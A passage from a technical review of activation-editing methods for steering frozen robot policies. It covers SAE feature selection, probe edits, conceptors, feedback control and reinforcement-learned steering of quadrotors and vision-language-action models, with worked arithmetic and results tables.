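| B | 0.90, 0.85, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.226 | 0.424 |
| C | −0.50, −0.54, −0.46, −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| D | 0.50, −0.49, 0.51, −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.493 |

B has the highest average correlation but the lowest score, because its correlation falls by half in two of the splits. C is negatively correlated with sideways speed, which does no harm because the steering policy can learn to push it the other way. D's correlation changes sign from one split to the next, so its relationship with sideways speed must depend on something else. The formula still ranks D second because it uses only absolute values. Checking that the sign stays the same across splits would catch this problem.

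The score also treats each feature separately, so three features that all track leftward speed could take the top three places and leave out the only one that tracks braking. The steering policy would then have no good way to slow the robot down.

### What happens without the SAE

To test whether the SAE and the ranking were worth using, Das and colleagues removed both and let the steering policy edit all 30 numbers directly. The task was to fly in a square, and the reward, layer and amount of training were unchanged.

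| | Formation error | Episodes without a collision | Robots reaching their goals safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Editing selected SAE features | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Editing all 30 numbers | 0.797 | 66.6% | 12.7% |

The formation error is the average relative deviation of the distances between the four robots from those in a perfect square. Editing all 30 numbers was much worse than not editing at all.

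The researchers' explanation is that the steering policy had more to control, and was no longer restricted to relevant features. At each step it had to choose 60 values, a gain and an offset for each of the 30 numbers. But reinforcement learning often works with that many values, so the size of the task may not be the main problem. The 30 numbers include the code for the robot's own motion, and the 2025 study had already shown that the frozen layers respond badly when a program replaces that code. A steering policy that starts with random edits to that code would probably crash the robot too often to learn much else.

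The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it removed the SAE and the selection at the same time. Testing the steering policy with only the neighbour and obstacle codes, or with the same number of randomly chosen SAE features, would help. If the neighbour and obstacle codes alone did nearly as well, an engineer could skip the SAE for networks that keep their inputs this separate.

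### Why SAEs did poorly in 2025 and well in 2026

In the 2025 study, editing SAE features left 2,896 collisions, about five times as many as the GRU did. Das and colleagues judged SAEs to be of limited use for this purpose, but a year later they centred their method on an SAE, using the same base policy.

In 2025, Das and colleagues suggested that information about danger is spread over many entangled parts of the activation and may not separate into individual features. Their results varied greatly with the SAE's size, the sparsity penalty and the choice of features, and some of the chosen features seemed to carry information about the robot's own motion.

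These explanations are incomplete, because the 2026 edits deliberately included features tied to the robot's own motion. For the velocity task, Das and colleagues selected features by their correlation with the robot's velocity, and 98.7% of episodes were still free of collisions, compared with 99.0% without edits. The rule against editing information about the robot's own motion therefore seems too strict. It may apply to replacing all of that information, but not to small changes made by a steering policy that loses reward whenever a robot crashes.

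The difference most likely comes from how the two studies computed the edits, although neither tested this directly. The 2025 study applied standard steering to features that were correlated with danger. The 2026 study trained a steering policy to choose a new edit at every step. For comparison, it also tried shifting the activation by a constant amount along the direction of the top-ranked SAE feature. Like the steering in the 2025 study, this fixed edit failed. In the formation task, it raised the error from 0.280 to 0.466, and no robot reached its goal safely.

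The kind of feature may also have mattered. A general "danger" feature covers both an obstacle on the left and a neighbour on the right, which call for opposite manoeuvres, so strengthening it gives the frozen layers no information about which way to turn. The GRU avoids this problem because it predicts what this particular robot is about to encounter. A steering policy can avoid it by editing features differently in different situations.

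Another difference is that the 2025 SAEs were trained only on unsafe activations, whereas the 2026 SAE was trained on activations from the policy's flights in general, which probably made it more accurate during ordinary flight. The 2025 test was also harder because it used only set-ups in which the policy had crashed, though the SAE edits still prevented almost half of the collisions. Training the 2026 steering policy on the 2025 features would show how much of the improvement came from learning the edits.

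### Features for an aim that the network does not represent

This ranking suits velocity and formation flying because some features probably track the robot's velocity and its neighbours' positions. But the frozen policy cannot observe cameras, so no feature can represent "a camera is watching". Ranking features by their correlation with camera exposure would mostly select features that correlate by coincidence.

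Das and colleagues therefore ranked the features by proxies that they expected to matter for avoiding a camera and that the frozen policy's flights do contain. These were sideways motion, heading changes, progress towards the goal, clearance from obstacles and risk of collision. The selected features give the steering policy ways to change the flight path, and its own inputs and reward determine when it uses them.

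This approach makes three assumptions. First, the chosen manoeuvres have to be the ones the new behaviour needs, which is plausible for flying around a watched zone but depends on the engineer's judgement. If the best response were to hover behind a pillar until a rotating camera had turned away, these manoeuvres might not identify the relevant features. Second, the frozen policy's flights have to contain enough of each manoeuvre for the correlations to be reliable. Third, changing a feature that correlates with sideways motion has to cause sideways motion.

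The camera experiment worked, so the selected features must have been good enough. But Das and colleagues did not compare them with features chosen at random or by other proxies, and a capable steering policy might have worked with many other sets. They acknowledge that "principled alternatives" for choosing features in such cases "remain open".

### From correlation to effect

The last of these assumptions is the easiest to test. A feature can track the robot's sideways speed even if no later layer uses it to control that speed, just as a speedometer measures a car's speed without controlling it.

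Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied this problem in language models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They prove that correlations in recorded data do not, in general, determine what an edit will do. Recorded activations vary only in certain directions, so two networks could behave identically on all the recorded activations yet respond quite differently to an edit in another direction. They also switched off single features in four combinations of model and SAE. When this changed the output, predictions based on correlation got the direction of the change right in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation.

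The choice of features also affects steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to a language model's input from features that change its output, and find that few do both strongly. Removing features with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective.

Evidence from robots is more mixed. Ahmed and colleagues named features in OpenVLA after upcoming movements, such as the arm going down, and kept a name only if it also fitted episodes not used to choose it. They then held single features at a high value while the robot ran. For twelve of fourteen kinds of movement, the share of steps with the named movement rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. This is encouraging for proxies like sideways motion, especially if engineers correlate features with the robot's next movement rather than its present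 one.

Jin and colleagues had less consistent results. In OpenVLA, switching off features whose activity changed at key moments of a task reduced success by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 to 4.5 points for features that were simply very active. In the part of π0.5 that generates actions, switching off almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail. This shows that the policy depends on those features, but not that they are useful for steering. Yet strengthening a feature they picked at random made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and it still completed all 30 trials. They describe choosing a feature and an edit strength for a desired change as an open problem.

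For the quadrotor, gradients would be a cheap addition to the ranking. Adding a small offset c to feature j changes the thrusts by approximately

c·J·dⱼ,

where J is the table introduced earlier, which relates small changes in the activation to changes in the thrusts. If J·dⱼ is close to zero in the situations where the robot needs the new behaviour, a small offset to the feature will hardly affect its flight, however high its correlation. Comparing these effects across features would also reveal when several of them do the same thing.

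However, the gradient covers only one step, while a detour takes many, and the frozen policy keeps correcting the robot's course throughout. A stronger test is to change one feature in short simulated flights and measure where the robot goes. *CorrSteer* (2025) does something similar for language models, using correlation to find candidate features and then discarding any that don't improve the results when edited. But testing features one at a time can miss those that work as part of a group. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that switching off single features in several VLAs had no effect in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task, which suggests that several features often carry the same information.

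SAEs may create some of these groups themselves. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* found that SAEs often split a quantity with several dimensions, such as the position of a robot's hand, into many features that each cover a small region. It proposes giving each feature a block of several numbers instead of one. When a fixed edit had to redirect a real arm to a different object, the arm completed the task in 93.3% of trials with block features and 75.0% with ordinary SAE features. A quadrotor's horizontal velocity has two dimensions, so block features might let a steering policy control it more completely with fewer features to choose.

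## Edits computed from recorded data, and what they do in large robot models

Once an engineer has chosen a layer, the easiest edits to try are those computed with a formula. They require only the network's weights or a few dozen recorded runs, whereas training a steering policy requires a reward and a lot of practice in simulation. Researchers have tested these edits mostly on VLAs, where they have changed how a robot arm grips a mug and which of two objects it picks up.

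A large effect can mean that the edit made a rare behaviour common, or that it produced something the policy had never done. The simplest way to tell is to count how often the behaviour occurs in unedited runs. If the robot grips the mug by its handle in even one of them, that grip isn't new, though using it every time may be. If the grip never appears in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), which is 6% after 50 runs. The robot may also often make the same movement in other situations, in which case the movement isn't new to the policy.

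### Fixed edits

Overwriting neurons takes the least preparation because it requires no recordings. Each layer of a VLA's language model contains a feed-forward block, whose output is

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·wᵢ.

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of neuron i for the input x, and wᵢ is a fixed vector. The model can turn any vector of this kind into probabilities for its next word, so Häon and colleagues could list the words each neuron makes more likely. They grouped neurons whose words shared a theme, such as "slow" or "up", and set fᵢ(x) to the same constant α for every neuron in the group.

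In simulation, groups of "fast" neurons produced movements 27.7% larger on average than groups of "slow" neurons did. On a real arm, only the "slow" neurons had a clear effect, and the "fast" ones gave about the same speed as no edit. The real-arm speed test also was not closed-loop. At each step, the researchers computed the edited commands but carried out the unedited one, so the edits never affected the robot's next observation.

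Häon and colleagues had already trained this policy on slow movements, because they deliberately varied the speed of the 120 demonstrations they used for finetuning. They did not label which demonstrations were slow. The edit let them use an English word to select one of these variants.

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) overwrote neurons in a navigation model to strengthen "forward" and suppress "turn". In a test of only five episodes, this reduced left turns by 19.3% but right turns by 0.8%.

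An engineer who has recordings with and without the desired behaviour can use them as Activation Addition uses two contrasting prompts:

d = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

x' = x + αd

Makowski and colleagues used this edit on AwareVLN, a navigation model that sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. With its usual camera, the model did this in about 12% of decisions. With a lower, fisheye camera like the one on their robot, the share fell to 3%. Adding d with α = 4 raised it to 100%, while a random direction of the same strength gave 1.6%. The edit therefore increased how often the model used a behaviour it already had.

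Without the edit, the robot succeeded in 37.2% of real-world trials. When an operator judged that it had failed, the researchers switched the edit on and let the robot try to recover, which raised the total success rate to 74.4%. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded 16 times without the edit and recovered from 16 of the 27 failures with it. The researchers did not test how often the robot would have recovered with more time or with a random edit.

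An SAE supplies directions without anyone having to label recordings. The edit is then

x' = x + αdⱼ,

where dⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j. Finding a useful feature is the hard part. As Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found, most features in the VLAs they studied correspond to memorised stretches of particular training demonstrations. Other features are general. One for grasping, for example, switches on briefly whenever the robot grasps something, in many different tasks.

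Swann and colleagues sorted thousands of features into general and memorised ones. They measured how many episodes each feature appeared in, how often it switched on within an episode and how long it stayed on. They labelled a sample by hand and trained a simple classifier on these measurements to label the rest. Adding the direction of a general feature produced the matching behaviour in other tasks and scenes, whereas adding that of a memorised feature pushed the robot into the action sequence of a single task.

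Both kinds of feature come from activations that the policy produced on recorded demonstrations. The edit can therefore trigger a movement when the policy would not normally make it, but there is no reason to expect a direction for a movement that appears in none of the recordings. The directions also depend on the training data. Finetuning on small datasets led to more memorised features, while the large and varied DROID dataset led to more general ones.

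### The smallest edit that changes a probe's reading

A fixed edit pushes equally hard whether or not the robot needs pushing. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid this with a linear probe, which estimates a quantity ξ from the activation:

ξ̂ = W·x + b.

The method fits a probe with parameters W and b to recorded activations with known values of ξ, such as the height of the gripper or whether the robot went on to take the mug by its handle. While the robot runs, the method computes the smallest shift u to the activations that brings the probe's output into the target interval [ξ_min, ξ_max].

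The formula for u takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose the reading is too high. A shift u changes it by W·u, so the smallest sufficient shift satisfies

W·u = ξ_max − ξ̂.

The size of W·u can never exceed ‖W‖·‖u‖, and it reaches that value only if u lies along W. Any other direction would need a longer shift for the same change. So u = kW for some number k, and substituting this into the condition gives k‖W‖² = ξ_max − ξ̂. Therefore

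u = (ξ_max − ξ̂)·W/‖W‖².

If the reading is too low, ξ_min takes the place of ξ_max. If the reading is already within the interval, u is zero.

For example, suppose that the activation has two numbers and that the probe estimates how far the robot will lift an object, in centimetres, as 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2. For x = (2, 1), the reading is 12 cm. If the limit is 10 cm, then ‖W‖² = 9 + 16 = 25 and

u = (10 − 12)·(3, 4)/25 = (−0.24, −0.32).

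The edited activation is (1.76, 0.68), which gives a reading of exactly 10 cm. This shift has length 0.4. Lowering only the second number would also give 10 cm, but would take a shift of length 0.5.

For x = (1, 1), the reading is 9 cm and the formula makes no edit. For x = (3, 1), the reading is 15 cm and the shift is two and a half times as long as the first shift. A fixed edit of (−0.24, −0.32) would lower every reading by 2 cm, which is unnecessary for (1, 1) and too little for (3, 1).

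Each layer of a VLA passes on one vector for every token, a small piece of the image or instruction. The probe takes the average of these vectors as input, and the edit adds the same u to each of them. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this is the smallest overall change that shifts the average by u.

The formula guarantees only the probe's output. To test whether changing that output also changes what the robot does, Buurmeijer and colleagues pushed activations along W at one layer at a time. Stronger pushes generally produced larger changes in the corresponding movement command, though the gripper responded less regularly. The probes predicted the robot's present state better than its next action. For the gripper's position, they explained 81–100% of the variation in recordings not used to fit them.

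### Tests on grasps and objects

Buurmeijer and colleagues then tested the edit on a frozen π0.5. They compared it with changing the instruction and with overwriting neurons as Häon and colleagues did. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted, in 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 real ones for each of the other tasks:

| Behaviour wanted | Unedited | Changed instruction | Overwritten neurons | Probe edit |
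|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Gripping a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choosing a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choosing a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The probe edit did best in every row and added only about 1% to the time the policy needs to compute an action. Overwriting neurons was far less predictable. It nearly matched the probe edit on the bowls but made the robot grip the bottle in the wrong place almost every time.

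None of these behaviours was new. The unedited robot chose the safe object about half the time and took the mug by its handle in 7 of 50 runs. The aim was arguably new for the mug, since gripping the rim puts one of the robot's fingers in the coffee and the policy showed little sign of avoiding that. But the edit depended on handle grips that already occurred, because the probe needed examples of them to learn how they differed from rim grips. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes to the 50 unedited runs, which gave the mug probe seven such examples.

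Despite the perfect scores on object choice, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% after 50 successes in 50 runs. The researchers counted a run as successful if the robot picked up and handled the right object, without checking whether it finished the job at the blender or oven. They state that the method does not guarantee safety and suggest combining it with filters that check the robot's actions.

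### Lift limits, and whether the movement was new

Another of their experiments is a closer test of new behaviour. In simulation, the robot had to lift objects either no more than 10 cm or at least 20 cm while carrying them. Changing the instruction had almost no effect. Overwriting neurons satisfied the upper limit in about 74% of runs and the lower limit in none. With the probe edit, the robot kept to the limits much more often than without it and still completed most of its tasks.

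Buurmeijer and colleagues also tried rejection sampling, which leaves the policy unedited. Like the policies that Gökmen and colleagues steered, π0.5 starts from random noise, so it can produce different chunks for the same observation. Each time the robot had to plan its next movement, the program drew multiple chunks and carried out one that respected the limit, or the one that came closest if none did. Even with 100 chunks to choose from, fewer than 10% of runs satisfied either limit, and computing the actions took almost seven times as long.

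This result suggests that suitable chunks were very rare. If each candidate had a 3% chance of being suitable, then 100 independent candidates would include at least one with probability

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The program must therefore have reached moments when the chance was well below that, or when no single chunk was enough. The probe edit succeeded far more often, so it must have done more than select from the chunks the policy was likely to produce at those moments. It changed the activations from which the policy computes its chunks, and so changed the range of chunks available.

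However, the experiment does not show that a high or low lift lies outside the policy's behavioural support. All 100 candidates start from the same observation and differ only in their noise. The policy may lift objects higher in other tasks, such as putting something on a shelf. Rejection sampling also selects one chunk at a time, but to reach 20 cm the robot may have to start climbing several chunks earlier, when all the candidates still look much alike. A run can also fail because of a single bad moment, so a success rate below 10% doesn't mean that suitable chunks were equally rare throughout.

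Action clipping, a much simpler method, did well on the same test. It leaves the policy unchanged and alters the policy's movement command whenever that command would break the limit. It worked for the upper limit without tuning, but needed a 4 cm safety margin for the lower one because the arm can rise only a little in each control step and so has to start early.

The success of clipping makes it less likely that the lift limits required a new motor skill. The arm could already move up and down, and the policy could finish its tasks from a somewhat different height. Clipping is the sensible first choice for a limit that an engineer can write in terms of the robot's position, and it doesn't require access to the network. A preference for gripping a mug by its handle is harder to enforce by clipping, because gripping the handle instead of the rim changes the whole approach, including the gripper's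 position and angle.

### Filtering an activation with conceptors

A probe edit moves the activation along one direction for each quantity. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* instead rescales many directions at once, using recordings of successful and failed attempts at a task. From each group it computes the covariance matrix R, which describes how much the activations vary in every direction, and from that a matrix called a conceptor:

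C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹.

I is the identity matrix, and a is a setting called the aperture. If the activations have variance λ along a direction, the conceptor multiplies their component in that direction by λ/(λ + a⁻²). This factor is close to 1 when the variance is large and close to 0 when it is small.

The next step combines the conceptor for successes, C₊, with the one for failures, C₋:

C = (C₊⁻¹ + (I − C₋)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹.

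The combined conceptor keeps directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. If a direction has the factor 0.9 in C₊ and 0.2 in C₋, its combined factor is 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.8 − 1), or about 0.73. If the factor is 0.9 in both, the combined factor is 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.1 − 1), or about 0.10, so a direction prominent in both groups is nearly removed.

Removing so much could disable the policy, so the edit mixes the conceptor with the identity:

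x' = [(1 − β)I + βC]x.

With β = 0.3, the two directions in the example keep 92% and 73% of their original size. The edit never makes a direction stronger.

The researchers fitted COAST's conceptors and chose its settings using 15 recorded attempts per task, then tested it on 30 new attempts per task in simulation. On ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, COAST raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 43% to 80%. Adding a single difference-of-means direction raised it by only 4 percentage points, and finetuning on the same 15 attempts lowered it by 3. COAST also raised the success rate of a diffusion policy without a language model from 32% to 46% on simulated kitchen tasks. On a real arm, it raised the average success rate over three tasks by about 40 points.

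The LIBERO gains partly reflect the choice of policy. Fully trained versions rarely fail on these tasks, so the researchers used versions from early in finetuning to get both successes and failures. A conceptor may help less when an engineer can simply finish the training.

The policies could already produce these behaviours before the edits, though sometimes very rarely. In one LIBERO task, success rose from 7% to 60%. A real robot had closed a microwave door only once in the recordings, and an edit computed using that one success raised the rate to 46%. Computing the contrast requires at least one success and one failure, so the researchers could not compute it for a task in which one policy never failed.

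Conceptors from one task often helped with another. The gain tended to be larger when the two tasks had similar failures (correlations of 0.30 and 0.49 on two benchmarks), but similarity between their successes made no measurable difference. A robot that has never succeeded at a task might therefore still benefit from recordings of a different one. The largest transfer gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers selected the best sources after testing them all.

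### Adjusting the edit by feedback

A feedback controller does not need to read the desired quantity from the activation, because it can measure the robot's behaviour directly. Babu and colleagues use this measurement to set the strength of ten neurons associated with motion words. With a target value c* and a measured value cₜ, the error is eₜ = c* − cₜ and the strength is

αₜ = K_P·eₜ + K_I·Σ e + K_D·(eₜ − eₜ₋₁).

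The first term reacts to the present error and the second to the errors accumulated so far. The third reacts to how quickly the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting. Babu and colleagues set the three gains to 4, 0.5 and 1, and kept α between 0 and 20.

Suppose the target height is 0.40 m and the arm has stayed at 0.25 m for 20 steps. The error is 0.15 m, so the first term is 0.6, the second is 0.5 × 20 × 0.15 = 1.5 and the third is zero. Together they give α = 2.1.

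The controller in this experiment aimed for twice the arm's initial height or for a speed of 30 cm/s. These targets were strictly new, since the unedited policy had never exceeded either value. On average, the robot stayed far below them, and the controller barely changed the arm's height or speed. In the four LIBERO suites, the unedited arm averaged between 11 and 18 cm/s, and the controller changed these averages by at most about 0.5 cm/s. Even a constant strength of 5 had little effect on the robot, so values like the one in the example may have been too weak.

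The controller had more influence on another set of simulated tasks, based on the BridgeData V2 dataset, where it raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and success from 40% to 45.8%. A version that Babu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning reached 21.4 cm/s with 48.9% success. Both speeds were still well short of the target.

### Why these edits do not carry over to cameras

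The quadrotor policy's activations do not represent cameras, so Das and colleagues tried the fixed SAE direction and the probe edit only on velocity tracking and formation flying. Velocity tracking improved slightly, and formation flying got worse.

Suppose someone recorded flights anyway and labelled each moment as watched or unwatched. If the cameras and goals were in the same places in every recording, a probe could learn to recognise the watched area from the robot's position relative to its goal. It would then keep steering robots away from that area even after the cameras were moved. If the cameras moved between recordings, the same activations would be labelled both watched and unwatched, and the probe would learn nothing useful for deciding where to fly.

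Conceptors would run into a similar problem. If an engineer sorted the recorded flights by exposure to cameras instead of by success, the least exposed robots would have passed to the left of a camera in some rooms and to the right in others, so their activations might have little in common. They might have high speed in common, since a faster robot usually spends less time in view wherever the cameras are. A fixed edit that made the robot fly faster might then reduce exposure a little, but it wouldn't steer the robot around cameras.

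Feedback control comes closest to a solution, because the controller could measure the distance to a watched zone. However, the controller of Babu and colleagues turns its error into a single number, which sets the strength of a fixed group of neurons. Whether a robot 50 cm inside a watched zone should go left, go right or speed up also depends on the nearby obstacles, the other robots and the goal. An engineer would have to write a rule that turns all of this information into edits, or let a network learn one by trial and error.

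## Learning the edit from a reward

The simplest way to train a network to choose edits would be to give it many situations labelled with the correct edit. The GRU that prevented quadrotor crashes had such labels, because its target was an activation that the policy produced a moment later. There are no labels for flying in a square or staying out of a camera's view, because the frozen policy wasn't trained to do either and there are no recordings to copy.

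Working out the labels by hand isn't practical either. An edit lasts a hundredth of a second, but its value depends on where the robots are several seconds later. Their positions also depend on all the edits in between and on what the other robots do.

Scoring the result is much easier, because a program can measure how far four robots are from forming a square without specifying how they should get there. Das and colleagues therefore train the steering policy by reinforcement learning. Early attempts are largely random and can crash the robots, so they train it in a simulator. For formation flying, the steering policy then ran on real Crazyflies without further training.

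### The training loop

The method is called closed-loop affine activation editing (CLAE). Each robot runs its own copy of the frozen policy, the SAE and the steering policy, and every step of a training flight goes as follows:

1. The frozen layers F turn the robot's observation into the activation x.
2. The SAE's encoder turns x into the code z.
3. The steering policy outputs a gain mⱼ and an offset cⱼ for each selected feature j.
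4. The program replaces each selected feature zⱼ with z'ⱼ = mⱼzⱼ + cⱼ and copies the other features unchanged.
5. The SAE's decoder turns the edited code into the activation x'.
6. The frozen layers G turn x' into four thrusts.
7. The simulator moves the robots, and a program computes each robot's reward.

After a batch of these steps, the algorithm updates only the steering policy's weights. It treats the SAE and the frozen layers as part of the environment, along with the motors and the air. It therefore needs only the edits and the rewards that followed, not a formula for how an edit affects the flight.

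The edit changes the SAE's reconstruction x̂ by

x' − x̂ = Σⱼ [(mⱼ − 1)zⱼ + cⱼ]·dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the decoder's direction for feature j and the sum runs over the selected features. A gain of 1 and an offset of 0 leave x̂ as it is.

### How a camera can affect the thrusts

The steering policy's input has two parts. One is the same for every task and contains the current strengths of the selected features and information about recent edits. The strengths matter because a gain of 2 has a large effect on a strong feature and none on an inactive one. The other part depends on the task and includes the robot's position and goal, along with the quantities described earlier, such as the distances to the watched zones.

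The frozen policy's input contains nothing about cameras, so a camera can affect the thrusts only through the gains and offsets. In real use, the robot therefore needs a map of the watched zones.

Training a controller with a reward does not give it access to the information used to compute that reward. Babu and colleagues trained one version of their VLA controller by reinforcement learning. Its only inputs are the activations of the ten neurons it sets, how they have changed since the last step, the previous edit and the time elapsed in the episode. The reward for raising the arm depends on the arm's height, but the controller never receives the height. It can learn when in a task to make larger edits, but it cannot respond to anything that doesn't affect those ten neurons.

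### What gains and offsets can do

In the quadrotor experiments, gains lie between 0.5 and 10 and offsets between −0.1 and 0.1. A feature with strength 0.5 can therefore fall to

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15

or rise to

10 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 5.1.

A silent feature has strength 0, so the gain has nothing to multiply and only the offset counts:

| Edit | Feature at 0.5 can move to | Silent feature can move to |
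|---|---|---|
| Gain only | 0.25 to 5 | 0 |
| Offset only | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Both | 0.15 to 5.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

Gains can strengthen or weaken what the frozen policy is already doing, but they cannot start a new behaviour. This seriously limits them with an SAE, because most of its features are inactive at any moment. If a feature for moving left is inactive while the robot flies straight ahead, no gain will make the robot turn left. An offset can activate the feature weakly. Once the robot starts to drift left, its new velocity enters F and may strengthen the feature, which a gain can then amplify.

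When Das and colleagues removed the offsets and trained the steering policy to choose only gains, almost all of the benefit disappeared. The formation error was 0.276, compared with 0.280 for the unedited policy and 0.086 with both gains and offsets. Gains alone also helped little in the velocity and camera tasks.

Gains would be redundant if the bounds on the offsets were wide enough. The steering policy receives zⱼ, so it could reproduce any gain mⱼ by choosing the offset (mⱼ − 1)zⱼ. Because the offset bounds are tight, the steering policy can make large changes only to features that the frozen policy has already made active, and can change the others only slightly. This probably helps keep the edited activation close to ones that G can handle.

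The researchers chose the bounds to keep training stable and do not guarantee safety. The bounds limit each feature but not the thrusts directly, and several permitted changes can add up in the same direction.

### The reward

The steering policy learns to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards over a flight and averages them over the N robots:

J = E[Σₜ γᵗ · (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ,ₜ].

E is the average over many flights. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the return averages over the robots, an edit that delays one robot can still increase the return if it helps the others hold the formation.

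All three quadrotor tasks use the same form of reward:

r = r_task + 2·r_stab − 50·C.

C is a score for crashes and contacts, and r_stab is −1 when C is above zero and 0 otherwise. Only the task term changes from one behaviour to another. For following a prescribed velocity, it is minus twice the velocity error, summed over the three axes. For camera avoidance, it mainly penalises being in or near a watched zone.

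For formation flying, the task term is the sum of a shape term and a goal term. The shape term compares the distances between the four robots with those in a square with 0.5 m sides. The program sorts the six distances, then compares the four shortest with 0.5 m and the two longest with the diagonal, 0.71 m, so it doesn't matter which robot takes which corner. The shape term also includes each robot's own distances to its teammates and to the centre of the group. The goal term is −1 at the start of the flight and rises to 0 as the robot reaches its goal.

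If all the distances are 20% too large, the shape term is −0.32. A robot halfway to its goal then receives −0.32 − 0.5 = −0.82 per step. One step of contact with C = 1 subtracts another 50 + 2 = 52, as much as about 63 such steps. This does not rule collisions out, because a perfect square would raise the reward by 0.32 per step, and keeping one for about 1.6 seconds would make up for a single step of contact, if we ignore the discount. Most crashes should be penalised more than this, since a robot that hits something may stay in contact with it or fall.

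A steering policy can have little incentive to steer if the terms of its reward are poorly balanced. Babu and colleagues rewarded their controller with the arm's height in metres at every step, plus a bonus of 100 to 1,000 for completing the task. Keeping the arm 5 cm higher for all 900 steps would add at most 0.05 × 900 = 45 to the total reward, less than half the smallest bonus.

As expected from this arithmetic, the controller mostly learned to do the original task a little better. When the aim was to raise the arm, average success over the four LIBERO suites rose from 71.37% to 73.88%, but average height rose by no more than 0.6 cm in any suite and fell by 2.8 cm in one. In the speed experiments, success rose to 76.12%, but average speed barely changed.

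Babu and colleagues normally began training from the strengths chosen by their feedback controller. When they started from random weights instead, the success rate fell from 75% to 65%.

### Why the Gaussian distribution failed

To learn by trial and error, the steering policy has to try different edits in similar situations. Its network therefore outputs a probability distribution for each gain and offset, and the program draws a value from it. Das and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares the outcome of each draw with the predicted outcome. It makes draws that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. PPO also removes the incentive to change the probability of a draw by more than a set fraction, often 10 or 20%, in one update.

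Most work of this kind uses a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Das and colleagues used a Beta distribution instead, whose density is proportional to

b^(α−1)·(1 − b)^(β−1) for b between 0 and 1.

The network outputs α and β, and the program converts b into a gain or an offset. In formation flying, 98.5% of episodes were collision-free under the Beta distribution, compared with 2.6% under a Gaussian and none under a squashed Gaussian, which uses the function tanh to squeeze every draw into a fixed range. No robot reached its goal safely under either Gaussian.

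One problem with the Gaussian is that its draws can lie outside the permitted range. Suppose an offset has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 31% of draws are above the upper limit of 0.1, and 7% are below the lower limit. If the program cuts a draw of 0.3 back to 0.1, the robot behaves as if the draw had been 0.1. But the algorithm adjusts the mean in proportion to (draw − mean)/variance, which is 25 for the draw of 0.3 and 5 for a draw of 0.1. Two draws that produce the same edit therefore change the network by very different amounts.

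*Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) describes the effect of clipping as a bias in the learning signal, which disappears if every possible draw lies within the range. "Noise" is perhaps a better term, because if we treat clipping as part of the environment, the updates are correct on average but vary more than they need to. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) points to related advantages of the Beta distribution. Unusual draws influence each update less than they do with a Gaussian, and training can start from an almost uniform distribution over the whole range.

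These effects are too small to explain the quadrotor result on their own. In a simulated moon landing, where 200 points count as success, Petrazzini and Antonelo obtained average scores of 267 with the Beta distribution and 226 with the Gaussian, so the Gaussian still learned the task. The squashed Gaussian did worst of all on the quadrotors, even though it never leaves the permitted range.

Das and colleagues suggest that both alternatives produce edits large enough to push the activation outside the region that the frozen layers can handle. The squashed Gaussian can do this because large draws pile up at the ends of its range. If the Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 before squashing, 46% of the draws fall in the outermost tenth of the range, compared with 10% for a uniform distribution.

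The comparison covers one task, and the other distributions might have worked with smaller initial edits. It is good evidence that the choice of distribution can determine whether this method works at all, but weaker evidence that the distribution must be a Beta.

### Perturbing a bottleneck

The other main design trained by reward is Z-Perturbation Reinforcement Learning (ZPRL), which Yu and colleagues used to steer robot arms. Their policies first summarise the camera images and joint readings in an embedding of several hundred numbers, then generate a chunk of actions from it. Between these two stages, the researchers insert a bottleneck, in which a small encoder compresses the embedding into a vector h, usually of 8 to 32 numbers, and a decoder expands h back into an embedding. They train the encoder and decoder on demonstrations so that the policy still produces the demonstrated actions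 from the decoded embedding.

An SAE learns to rebuild the whole activation, including parts that don't affect the robot's actions, so someone has to select the useful features. The bottleneck can hold little beyond what the actions depend on, so ZPRL can edit all of its numbers without ranking them.

The edit is

h' = h + λΔ.

A small network chooses Δ, whose entries lie between −1 and 1, and the fixed scale λ limits the size of the change. The frozen policy then generates the chunk from the decoded h'. The reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise.

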